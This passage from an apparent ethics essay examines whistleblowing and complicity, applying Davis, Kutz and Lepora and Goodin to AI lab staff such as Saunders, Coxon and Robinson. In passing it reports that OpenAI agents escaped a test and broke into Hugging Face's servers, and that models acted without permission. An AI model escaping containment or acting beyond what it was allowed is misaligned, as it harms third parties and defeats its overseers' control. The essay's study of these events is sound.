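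Boisjoly's account gives Kline some support on the paradox of failure. Boisjoly thought it unconscionable that managers wouldn't tell the whole truth "so that the program could go forward with proper corrective ...". NASA meant to fly the shuttle again, and future crews would depend on the commission understanding what cold did to the seals. Boisjoly says that NASA managers were looking hard for another cause, and that they spent two or three weeks trying to show that a photograph of a joint revealed a twisted O-ring after he had told them it was a smear of grease. His testimony could therefore still prevent further harm.

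The same account also supports Davis. Boisjoly was angry about the deception itself and his own part in it. He had spent hours explaining the joints to managers, and later realised they had used his answers to make themselves look knowledgeable. Because he had both motives, his case can't show which of the two theories is right.

The Pinto case fits the older view better. Ford kept selling the car for years after its own crash tests showed that the fuel tank could leak in a rear-end collision, and waited until 1978 to recall about 1.5 million cars. An engineer who went public in 1973 would have had a fair chance of preventing deaths. De George also accepted that people may have to make considerable sacrifices to prevent great harm, so the paradox of burden is mainly an objection to a cruder theory than his.

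Missing harm is the hardest of the three to explain away. Defenders of the older view could count every deception as a harm, but then "serious harm" would no longer distinguish a company that rigs a contract from one that poisons a river.

### Davis's six conditions

Davis's alternative starts from the fact that whistleblowers have usually been closely involved in what they reveal. Kenyon, in *Repercussions and responsibility*, summarises the theory. An employee must blow the whistle when:

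1. she knows about the wrong because of her involvement in the organisation;
2. she is a voluntary member of it;
3. she believes that what it is doing is morally wrong;
4. she believes that her involvement contributes to the wrong, which will probably continue unless she reports it;
5. she has good reason for both beliefs;
6. both beliefs are true.

The theory requires inside knowledge, so it doesn't apply to a burglar who finds incriminating papers. It also requires voluntary membership, which excludes a conscript and may weaken the duty of an engineer whose right to stay in the country depends on her job. The theory can cover cases with no serious harm, because the organisation only has to be doing wrong. Davis's own wording, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, is stricter than Kenyon's in one way, because it requires the wrong to be serious.

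The obligation to warn the public depends mainly on the fourth condition. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes Davis as deriving this obligation from complicity rather than from the ability to prevent harm. The obligation can therefore hold even when a warning would not prevent the harm, and even when giving it requires a large personal sacrifice. You may not help defraud a stranger to keep your savings, even though you may refuse to spend them on rescuing one. *Speaking Truth to Power* (Jing, 2023) explains that, on this view, complicity is wrong in itself, whatever its consequences.

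The last two conditions protect a company from sincere people who are mistaken. Blake Lemoine believed that Google was wronging a conscious being, but he lacked good reason to believe it, so on Davis's theory he had no duty to disclose anything.

Davis doesn't explicitly require employees to go through internal channels, but his fourth condition partly has that effect. If Ruth's managers would correct the announcement after a complaint, the wrong won't continue and she needn't go further. Davis also doesn't require evidence that would convince an outsider, so Ruth could have a duty to make an accusation that nobody else can check. That duty seems too strong when the accusation would also damage particular people.

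The conditions also leave out what the employee stands to lose. Kenyon objects that most theories of whistleblowing are built around a single typical whistleblower, although reprisals fall much harder on some people than on others, and proposes that those with more status and security should have a stronger duty. This seems right for AI labs, where a famous scientist can have another job within a week and a junior tester on a temporary contract may not. Davis can reply that nobody may take part in a serious wrong just because they would suffer for refusing, but employees usually suffer much less for refusing than for telling the public.

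Kline mainly objects that Davis can't explain why governments and the public encourage whistleblowers, despite the damage to companies and the jobs that people lose. They presumably do so because of what the disclosures achieve, and would care just as much about a disclosure by an employee who took no part in the wrongdoing. But the purpose of a law can differ from the duty of the person it protects. For example, the state protects witnesses to convict criminals, while a witness may testify simply because she has sworn to tell the truth. Kline's objection shows that complicity can't fully explain whistleblowing, but it doesn't show that complicity creates no duty.

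### Civil servants and lab employees

In *Obligatory Whistleblowing*, Boot (2019) argues on grounds of complicity that civil servants can have an obligation to disclose government wrongdoing. The argument suits civil servants well because governments act through their officials. An official who processes the paperwork for an unlawful programme helps to run it, even if she privately disapproves.

Boot doesn't think this makes disclosure innocent. In *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing* (2019), Boot sets out several reasons to regard releasing state secrets as a pro tanto wrong. Officials often swear to keep them, and releasing them may endanger national security. The most common reason is that the leaker makes a decision that belongs to elected representatives, and so claims a larger say than other citizens have.

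Boot would give leakers a full legal defence only if the leak served the public interest, they had no better option left, and they kept the harm to a minimum. Boot defines the public interest as the interests people share as members of the public, not the sum of what each of them wants. Leakers would have no defence if the leak didn't serve that interest, and would usually get a lighter sentence instead of a full defence if it did but was premature or careless.

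Lab employees differ from civil servants in two ways, one that weakens the case against disclosure and one that weakens the case for it. Nobody elected the managers of an AI company, so an employee who overrides the managers' decision to keep something secret doesn't take a decision away from voters. That removes the most common objection to leaking, though she would still be breaking a promise and might help an attacker. But a civil servant works for the citizens whom the government is deceiving, so she can more easily say that disclosure is part of her job than a lab employee, who works for a business. The lab employee can still be complicit, because complicity depends on what a person contributes to a deception, whether or not she holds public office.

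### When silence is participation

*On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out the wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it. For example, a manager who drafts a false announcement with the chief executive is a joint author of the lie. People whose involvement has no causal effect are less than complicit, and this can include some who deliberately look away. An employee who only reads the announcement and disapproves probably belongs in this group.

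In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, whether or not their part made any difference. His example is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew affected the outcome much. His argument matters in a large company, where almost any employee can truthfully say that a misleading announcement would have gone out without her.

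Three current or former employees of Ruth's lab now know about the 30 failures. Priya published a paper showing that the safeguard worked on an earlier model, and the announcement cites the paper. Marek maintains the computers the model runs on and never speaks for the company. Elena helped write Priya's paper and left six months ago.

The notes *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* give a formula for how much blame a contributor deserves:

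blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

Responsibility depends on whether the person acts voluntarily, knows she is contributing, and knows the act is wrong. Contribution depends on factors such as how central her part is, how close it is to the wrong, and whether she can reverse it. Shared purpose is how much she wants what the wrongdoer wants.

None of the three wants the public misled, so shared purpose is zero. This example assumes that the deception has a badness of 10 and that Priya's paper contributes 0.4 out of 1. Before she learns about the failures, her responsibility is zero, and so is her blame, even though people already rely on her paper. Once she knows, her responsibility might rise to 0.8, which gives a score of 0.8 × 10 × 0.4 = 3.2. Marek knows as much as she does, but if his contribution is 0.01, his score is only 0.08. The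 units are arbitrary, and the formula is only as good as the guesses that go into it. But it shows that a person can become blameworthy by learning something, without doing anything new.

It also, oddly, includes badness only in the first half. Unless the measure of shared purpose also reflects badness, a person who hopes a trivial lie succeeds gets as much blame from the second half as one who hopes a deadly lie does.

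Priya's silence makes her complicit, because the company is using her paper as evidence for something it doesn't show. She can correct this without revealing a secret by saying publicly that she tested an earlier model and that her results don't support claims about the new one. Scientists often make such corrections, and a confidentiality agreement that forbade this one would require her to mislead her readers. The correction is enough to end her complicity, though she may still have to reveal the failure rate to protect the people in danger.

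Marek, by contrast, helps the company but hardly helps the deception. If keeping the computers running made him complicit in every false announcement, the people who clean the offices would be complicit too. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* (Santoro, 2023) similarly argues that people in a hierarchy differ in how much power they have to resist an unjust practice, and so in how responsible they are for it.

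Even so, Marek's silence could contribute to misleading the public if others used it as evidence. When Morton Thiokol's engineers and managers discussed the launch, only Boisjoly and Thompson kept arguing against it, and most of the others said nothing. Boisjoly writes that after the disaster, the general manager spoke to some of the silent engineers and presented what they told him as support for the decision to launch. If Ruth's lab told a journalist that none of its engineers had raised a concern, Marek's silence would help support that claim, so he should at least tell his managers that he has a concern.

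Some philosophers would ask more of Marek. They hold that people who deal with one another owe each other honest discussion of what they are about to do, so someone who nods along with a bad plan is complicit even if objecting would not have stopped it. This explains why nodding along seems worse than failing to prevent something. It also gives Marek a duty he can meet inside the company, by raising his objections with the people who wrote the announcement.

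### Whether resigning quietly is enough

For Marek, it probably is. He contributes only in a small way, by continuing to work, and that ends when he leaves. After that, he has no more to do with another misleading announcement than anyone else who reads it.

Priya can't end her complicity so easily, because the company can keep citing her paper after she leaves. Elena no longer works for the lab, but she knows that people rely on something she helped write, and she could correct them. Lepora and Goodin grade contributions partly by whether they can be reversed. Elena can still reverse hers, which gives her a reason to act now. Ross's duty of reparation, which requires people to put right their own past wrongs, supports the same conclusion. She did nothing wrong when she wrote the paper, but leaving it uncorrected now that she knows better would be harder to excuse.

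On Kutz's account, people who resign bear less responsibility. A person who resigns no longer intends to take part, so she isn't acting together with the company in what it does afterwards. She remains accountable for what she took part in before she left. On this view, Elena would have a reason to correct the paper, but she wouldn't be complicit in the new deception.

Davis's theory covers only current employees, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says many find counterintuitive. A researcher could then escape a duty to tell the truth by resigning before it became inconvenient. Davis could reply that the duty is meant to prevent complicity, which the researcher avoids by leaving. But that works only if leaving ends her contribution, as it does for Marek but not for Elena.

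A quiet exit can also mislead on its own. If Priya posts a warm farewell, praises the lab's commitment to safety and says nothing else, readers will think she is satisfied with it. She doesn't have to explain why she left, but she shouldn't give people a reason to trust the announcement more than she does.

Resigning may also make things worse. Priya's replacement may be happy to write the next reassuring paper, whereas Priya could have refused and told her managers why. But someone who stays to change the company should be able to say what she has changed, because a good salary gives her a motive to believe she can do more from inside.

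### How plainly an employer deceives

Before employees worry about complicity, they need to know whether their employer is deceiving the public. The table below runs from the plainest deception to conduct that may not be deceptive. A secretly broken commitment is near the top because outsiders can compare what the company promised with what it did.

| What the lab does | Example | What an employee would have to show |
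|---|---|---|
| Makes a false statement | It announces that nobody got past the safeguard | One test in which somebody did |
| Secretly breaks a commitment | It promised outside testers four weeks with each model, and gave them one | The promise and the dates |
| Creates a misleading impression | It says that 50 outside experts tested the model, but not that they found serious faults | What the experts found, and what readers would wrongly conclude |
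| Publishes selectively | It publishes five tests the model passed and holds back two it failed | The missing results, and a reason why readers expected a full record |
| Openly changes a commitment | It announces that outside testers will no longer get early access | No deception so far, though perhaps a broken promise |

True statements can mislead as badly as false ones. Boisjoly says that Morton Thiokol's lawyers advised the engineers to answer the commission's questions with only "yes" or "no" and to volunteer nothing. An engineer who followed that advice could have told no lies and still left the commission with a false picture of how the managers decided to launch. Boisjoly instead gave a commission member a packet of his memos.

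Selective publication is the hardest case to judge. Every company chooses what to publish, and nobody expects a car advertisement to list the car's faults. But readers of a scientific paper assume the researchers would have published the opposite result if they had found it. So the more a company presents its output as research, the more it misleads people by leaving out unfavourable findings.

An insider needs evidence both that her employer is deceiving people and that the subject is serious enough to justify what she would disclose. An outright lie can matter less than a selective account of the facts. Nobody needs to expose a false statement about the office recycling, but a selective account of a deadly product may lead to deaths.

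### Jeffrey Wigand and Brown & Williamson

Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist, became head of research at the American cigarette maker Brown & Williamson in 1989. The company fired him in March 1993. He was already under a confidentiality agreement. Later that year, after the company sued him, he signed a stricter one to keep his severance pay and his family's health insurance, as one of his daughters needed expensive medical care.

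In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson, told a congressional committee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Brown & Williamson's lawyer had written the opposite in a 1963 memo: "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." The memo became public along with thousands of other pages that a paralegal had copied.

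Wigand began secretly advising the Food and Drug Administration. In November 1995, he testified in Mississippi's lawsuit against the tobacco companies, despite a Kentucky court order meant to keep him quiet. He said that Sandefur had lied to Congress, that lawyers had removed damaging material from the minutes of a scientific meeting, and that the company had kept a suspected carcinogen in pipe tobacco because removing it would hurt sales. CBS had recorded an interview with him but held it back at first because its lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue the network for encouraging him to break his agreement.

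The company denied his allegations and sued him for theft, fraud and breach of contract. Its investigators compiled a dossier of about 500 pages to portray him as a habitual liar. The Wall Street Journal checked the dossier and found that much of it was not backed by solid evidence. Brown & Williamson dropped the lawsuit in 1997 as part of a wider settlement. In 2006, a federal judge found that the company and other cigarette makers had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine.

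The judge's finding establishes that there was a deception about a product that was killing around 400,000 Americans a year, and few whistleblowing cases have a stronger factual basis. The finding doesn't prove everything Wigand said, and Sandefur never faced a perjury charge.

Wigand's promise of confidentiality does little to weaken the case for his speaking out. He could have lost his daughter's insurance if he had refused to sign the stricter agreement, so he may not have signed voluntarily. Even if he did, smokers could reasonably reject any principle that let a company buy silence about what its cigarettes did to them. The agreement could still properly protect recipes and plans for new brands, and his reasons for speaking did not justify giving those to a competitor.

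The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Davis's theory has trouble with Wigand's case because he no longer worked for the company. The theory also seems to miss what was most important about his testimony. He had certainly contributed to the business as its head of research, but people wanted to hear from him because he could explain to regulators and courts how the company thought about nicotine. A retired scientist with the same knowledge and no part in the deception would have had nearly as strong a reason to testify.

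Like Wigand, Harley Copp spoke out after he had left his company. Copp, a former Ford executive who had been in charge of crash testing, told a California jury that senior managers had gone ahead with the Pinto although they knew that the fuel tank was vulnerable and would be cheap to fix. Former employees are more often able to speak than people who still depend on the company, so a theory of whistleblowing that excludes them leaves out many of the most useful witnesses.

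### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, such as job losses. Wired relied on four unnamed people close to the matter. At least two members of the economic research team had left in the preceding months. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was under growing pressure to advocate for the company as well as to do rigorous research.

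OpenAI replied that the team does rigorous work that helps the public understand how AI is affecting the economy, including where it may cause disruption. It added that it had expanded the team's scope after hiring its first chief economist. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had written to staff that the company shouldn't avoid difficult subjects. But he said that because OpenAI was releasing the technology as well as studying it, the company should work on solutions and not only publish about problems.

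If the unnamed sources are right, OpenAI published selectively. Wired described a general reluctance to publish, which is much harder to check than managers' refusal to release a particular paper. OpenAI was probably not trying to hide every sign of disruption, because it also published some research that could worry workers. In September 2025, it released GDPval, a test that compared AI models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI found that the best models were coming close to the professionals on many of those tasks.

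The departures are evidence that some of the researchers were unhappy with the arrangement, which Cunningham was in a good position to observe, but they aren't enough to show that OpenAI misled the public. Kwon's position doesn't settle whether it did, since a company can sincerely prefer solutions and still find that preference useful when a study is embarrassing.

An economist who stays on such a team is in a position like Priya's. Her paper may be accurate, but readers will misjudge the overall evidence if they assume the company would have published the opposite finding too. She can avoid contributing to that mistake by stating in each paper that the company decides which results to release. She could also ask OpenAI to list its studies publicly before the results are known, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. If the company refused both the disclosure and the list, she would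 have better evidence of selective publication than the departures provide.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safety measures in place. In February 2026, Anthropic published a new version without that unilateral commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* lists the decision among several signs of a gap between the company's warnings and its conduct.

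Anthropic answered that if one careful company paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it no longer made sense for the company to bind itself alone when competitors were moving so fast. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors and people praised it for making the commitment anyway.

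The company announced the change and published the new text, so the change itself didn't deceive anyone. An employee who thinks it was a terrible decision can say so or leave, but staying doesn't by itself make her complicit in a deception. The Next Web also quotes Evan Hubinger's public statement that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Such statements from staff make it harder to mistake the policy for a guarantee.

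Anthropic may still have broken a promise, because announcing a change of mind doesn't end the obligation to keep it. But the policy was never as firm as an ordinary promise. The 2023 version allowed the company to revise it with the approval of its board, and to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency if a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe. A 2024 version went further and allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Careful readers knew the commitment had exceptions, but many other people probably heard only that Anthropic would stop if it had to, and some may have taken jobs there because of it.

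The timing could change this assessment. If Anthropic's leaders had decided long before February that they wouldn't pause alone, but let staff keep telling the public that they would, then the policy was misleading during that period. The published versions can't settle this, because they show the company's commitments but not what its leaders privately intended. An insider's dated messages could settle it, and would be better grounds for disclosure than the change of policy.

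Employees who defended the old commitment in public have a smaller duty that doesn't depend on what the leaders intended. A researcher who told job applicants in 2025 that Anthropic would pause on its own was right at the time. If she knows that one of them is still relying on what she said, she should tell that person the policy has changed.

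## What AI lab staff have disclosed, and how

An employee who decides to correct a misleading statement or warn of a danger still has to choose what to reveal. The best-known lab staff who spoke out between June 2024 and October 2026 revealed little, mostly giving opinions about their companies and asking for new rules. Among them, only William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, described a specific weakness that outsiders could hardly have known about.

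### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that two of the signatories came from DeepMind and that about half signed anonymously. Saunders signed the letter and later attached its full text to his *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024).

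The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that the public doesn't, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Without effective regulation, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

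1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with equity and other benefits that people have already earned;
2. to give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets and other intellectual property;
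4. not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The letter revealed no secrets, and only its last principle would protect staff who did. The signatories accepted that, even under this principle, staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should use an anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

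OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members and its own safety leaders, but the signatories had asked for a process that also reaches regulators and an independent body. A manager and an employee could therefore sincerely disagree about whether the company had an adequate channel.

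The signatories relied mainly on the duty to warn, since they thought they knew things others didn't and thought nobody better placed would speak. Some wrote that they feared retaliation, which is probably why some signed anonymously. The drawback of anonymity is that nobody can ask those signatories what they have seen.

### William Saunders's testimony

Saunders resigned from OpenAI after three years there and testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. Much of his testimony was opinion or forecast. He thought that artificial general intelligence might be only three years away, and that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" when it tested for dangerous capabilities. He also said that the team responsible for working out how to control much more capable systems no longer existed, and that its leaders had resigned after struggling to get resources.

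His most specific claim was that, for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

This was probably confidential, since few companies let staff discuss weaknesses in their security. But Saunders spoke in the past tense and didn't say where the weaknesses were, so a thief would have learned almost nothing, though the senators learned what to ask OpenAI about. He also contrasted his claim with the company's public assurances that it took security seriously, which makes the duty not to go along with a deception relevant, as well as the duty to warn. And he appealed to fairness, saying that if an organisation imposes serious risks on everyone, the public and the scientific community must have a part in deciding how to reduce them.

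Saunders expected OpenAI to answer that it was improving, and told the senators that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time. Later reporting gives his general complaint some support. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who say staff raised security concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. When OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, several former employees weren't surprised. But a hidden recorder has little to do with access controls, so none of this confirms what Saunders said about GPT-4.

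### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that work. The number of signatories later rose to more than 1,300, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

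The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI. An employee who signs alongside her own bosses is hardly being disloyal, and she risks much less than the people who signed the 2024 letter. She also isn't leaking her company's belief that it may soon automate research if the company's leaders signed the same sentence.

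John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry may need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A researcher who privately wants to slow down may say nothing because she thinks she is alone. A long list of signatories shows her that she isn't, without anyone having to reveal a secret.

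The statement did not accuse the companies of anything. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps, partly in response to it, to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

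Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in early September 2026, he wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly". Nolan quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand them but are "locked in a race to get there first".

These are judgements, and apart from the private fears of executives, he revealed little that a company could call confidential. He released no documents or test results. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. When he resigned, after four months at Anthropic, he was therefore forecasting a problem rather than reporting wrongdoing there.

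Coxon appealed more openly than the others to the duty to avoid complicity. He asked researchers at the labs whether they should quietly keep working because "it's happening anyway", an excuse that fails on Kutz's account of complicity.

Coxon also gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving when he did. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Anthropic staff must stay six months before any equity vests, and he left two months short of that. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, so even a small stake could have been worth a lot. Unlike Kokotajlo at OpenAI, Coxon faced no threat of losing something he had already earned. He still held equity in OpenAI.

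Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press's request for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly backed Coxon while still working at Anthropic. Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He also said that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can nudge them towards better behaviour. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

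Marks revealed something about his colleagues' opinions without saying who had told him what, so no individual could complain that he had betrayed a confidence. Hubinger and Marks also stayed in their jobs, which made their statements more useful in one way. Someone who resigns in anger may exaggerate, whereas they still had to answer to their managers. But they kept their salaries, so they gave up less than Coxon did to say much the same thing.

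### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that, by his own account, he also led the writing of the safety reports that came with OpenAI's major launches. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic in October 2026.

Robinson criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, looking for problems and improving its guardrails in response. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wanted labs to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup prevent one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

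As evidence, he cited an incident that OpenAI had made public in July, when a group of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Readers could therefore judge his argument without taking his word for anything secret. His former job still mattered, because people who had trusted the safety reports learned that the person in charge of writing them thought the company was not careful enough, though he didn't say that any report was false.

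*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson as writing that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. That answers the complaint about care, but not his claim that trial and error is the wrong method for this technology.

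### Which promises these warnings strained

The table lists what each statement revealed and which obligations it was in tension with. The third column shows whether a typical non-disparagement clause would have forbidden the statement, even if the speaker was not bound by one.

| Statement | Confidential facts revealed | Forbidden by a non-disparagement clause? | Strain on loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
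| Right to Warn | None | Yes | Moderate |
| Saunders | Probably one, in outline | Yes | Strong |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None | Hardly | Very little |
| Coxon | What executives say in private, without documents | Yes | Strong |
| Hubinger and Marks | Colleagues' opinions, in general terms | Probably | Mild |
| Robinson | None needed for his main argument | Yes | Moderate |

Most of these were public warnings that revealed no secrets, and they conflicted with loyalty to the employer much more than with confidentiality. They would also have broken non-disparagement clauses, but OpenAI and Anthropic had largely dropped those clauses by the time their staff spoke. Liguori, at Google DeepMind, is the clearest example of someone who spoke despite a clause still in her contract.

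These cases are a biased sample, however. Insiders who take confidentiality seriously will either stay silent or share only opinions, so the public will mostly hear opinions regardless of what insiders know. The public would see this pattern if labs had few dangerous secrets, but also if they had many and their confidentiality agreements worked.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job".

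In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press. They wrote that if normal conduct can become grounds for dismissal within a month, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter also describes how Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no specifics. Outsiders can't tell who is right. An employer may have good reasons not to publish details about its staff, but other employees will find it hard to stay within a limit the company doesn't explain.

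### What outsiders can check

A warning without evidence asks people to trust the speaker. Several of these have a milder form of the problem with Sharma's letter.

How serious the problem is depends on the claim. Readers can assess Robinson's argument with hardly any trust, because the breach was public and anyone can ask whether trial and error suits a technology that fails in this way. Readers can't check Marks's factual claim about senior employees, but Anthropic could by surveying its staff anonymously. A Senate committee could investigate what Saunders said about access controls by asking OpenAI for its records. But no document in Anthropic's files could show that Hubinger is right to put the risk of extinction above 10 percent. That estimate was news mainly because of who gave it, as the number isn't unusual. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher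 gave a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of advanced AI.

The number of people who repeat a warning is poor evidence that it is true. Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's 2024 post on leaving OpenAI, which complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", had 6.1 million, and Sharma's letter had about 1 million in two days. Coxon's reasons weren't enough better than Sharma's to explain the hundredfold difference. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was already turning against data centres, and that an "availability cascade" may have helped spread Coxon's post. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use this term for the process by which a belief, true or false, seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence.

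Still, people sometimes act on warnings they can't check. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. A warning that reveals no confidential information can start a political debate, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a cryptographer who has fully broken a signature scheme can hand over the code and let anyone check that it recovers keys and forges signatures. An attack that only speeds up an existing one is much harder to check and often needs human experts. Most safety warnings are also hard to check, because even with a complete set of test results, an outsider may not be able to judge whether the test was a good one.

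Independent evaluators working inside a lab could check an employee's claim without anyone publishing it. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. An assessor who sees only what the company chooses to show may never see the test that worries an employee.

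### Marketing or lobbying

Huamani reports that some sceptics see AI companies' warnings of a threat to humanity as advertising, meant to make their products seem all-powerful. A system powerful enough to threaten humanity could presumably also do a lot of commercially valuable work. Parts of Coxon's post do resemble advertising, such as his promise of "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight". OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares at the time.

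Coxon denied that it was a marketing stunt, and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation because he had left before his equity vested. This is good evidence that he was not trying to promote Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI, in which he still had a stake, though he criticised that company at least as harshly. Marketing is also a poor explanation for what Saunders and Robinson disclosed, because a company promoting itself would not want customers to hear that hundreds of engineers could have stolen its product, or that its culture is broken.

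*Pacing the Frontier* is easier to criticize because it plainly was coordinated lobbying, in the sense that company leaders signed it and it asked a government for something. The suspicion is that the leading companies want rules that would hold back their rivals or protect their own lead. But if competition stops each company from slowing down, an honest signatory would also ask for something that binds everyone, so we can't infer the leaders' motives from the request.

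Their behaviour is better evidence, but it is mixed. OpenAI started training a much more powerful model within weeks of the statement, but Constantin reports that it shelved the launch of an upgraded Astra model around the start of October after it failed safety tests. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leaders would be more convincing if they gave something up to do this.

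None of this settles whether the warnings are true. Giving up equity is a sign of sincerity, but Lemoine was also sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. A claim can also be correct even if a company profits from it.

### What secrecy rightly protects

Insiders who think their employer is hiding something can forget that employers are right to keep a lot of information secret, most clearly security details. If Saunders had told the Senate how to get around OpenAI's access controls before the flaws were fixed, he would have helped the thieves he was warning about. Once the flaws are fixed, this reason for secrecy weakens, and the same details may be safe to publish.

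Dangerous methods may need to stay secret for longer. A set of prompts that makes one model explain how to grow a pathogen might also work on another company's model, long after the first company has fixed the problem. Publishing the prompts would endanger largely the same people the insider wants to protect, so it is hard to see how it could count as warning them.

Labs also hold a lot of personal data, including users' conversations and employees' messages. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email as its reason for firing her. She said the company had granted the access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. Whatever happened in her case, an inbox contains messages from many people who have done nothing wrong, and an insider who searches one for evidence is accountable to them as well as to the company.

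The case for protecting trade secrets looks weaker, since a company that loses one mainly loses money. But an insider who fears a race between labs has another reason to keep them, because publishing the method behind a new model would let every competitor use it and speed up the race.

Outsiders gain nothing when a danger to them is kept secret to spare a company embarrassment or a fall in its share price. But good and bad reasons for secrecy often apply to the same document. One memo may describe a failed test that the public ought to know about, name the people who ran it, and explain how to make the model fail again.

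### A danger announced without its method

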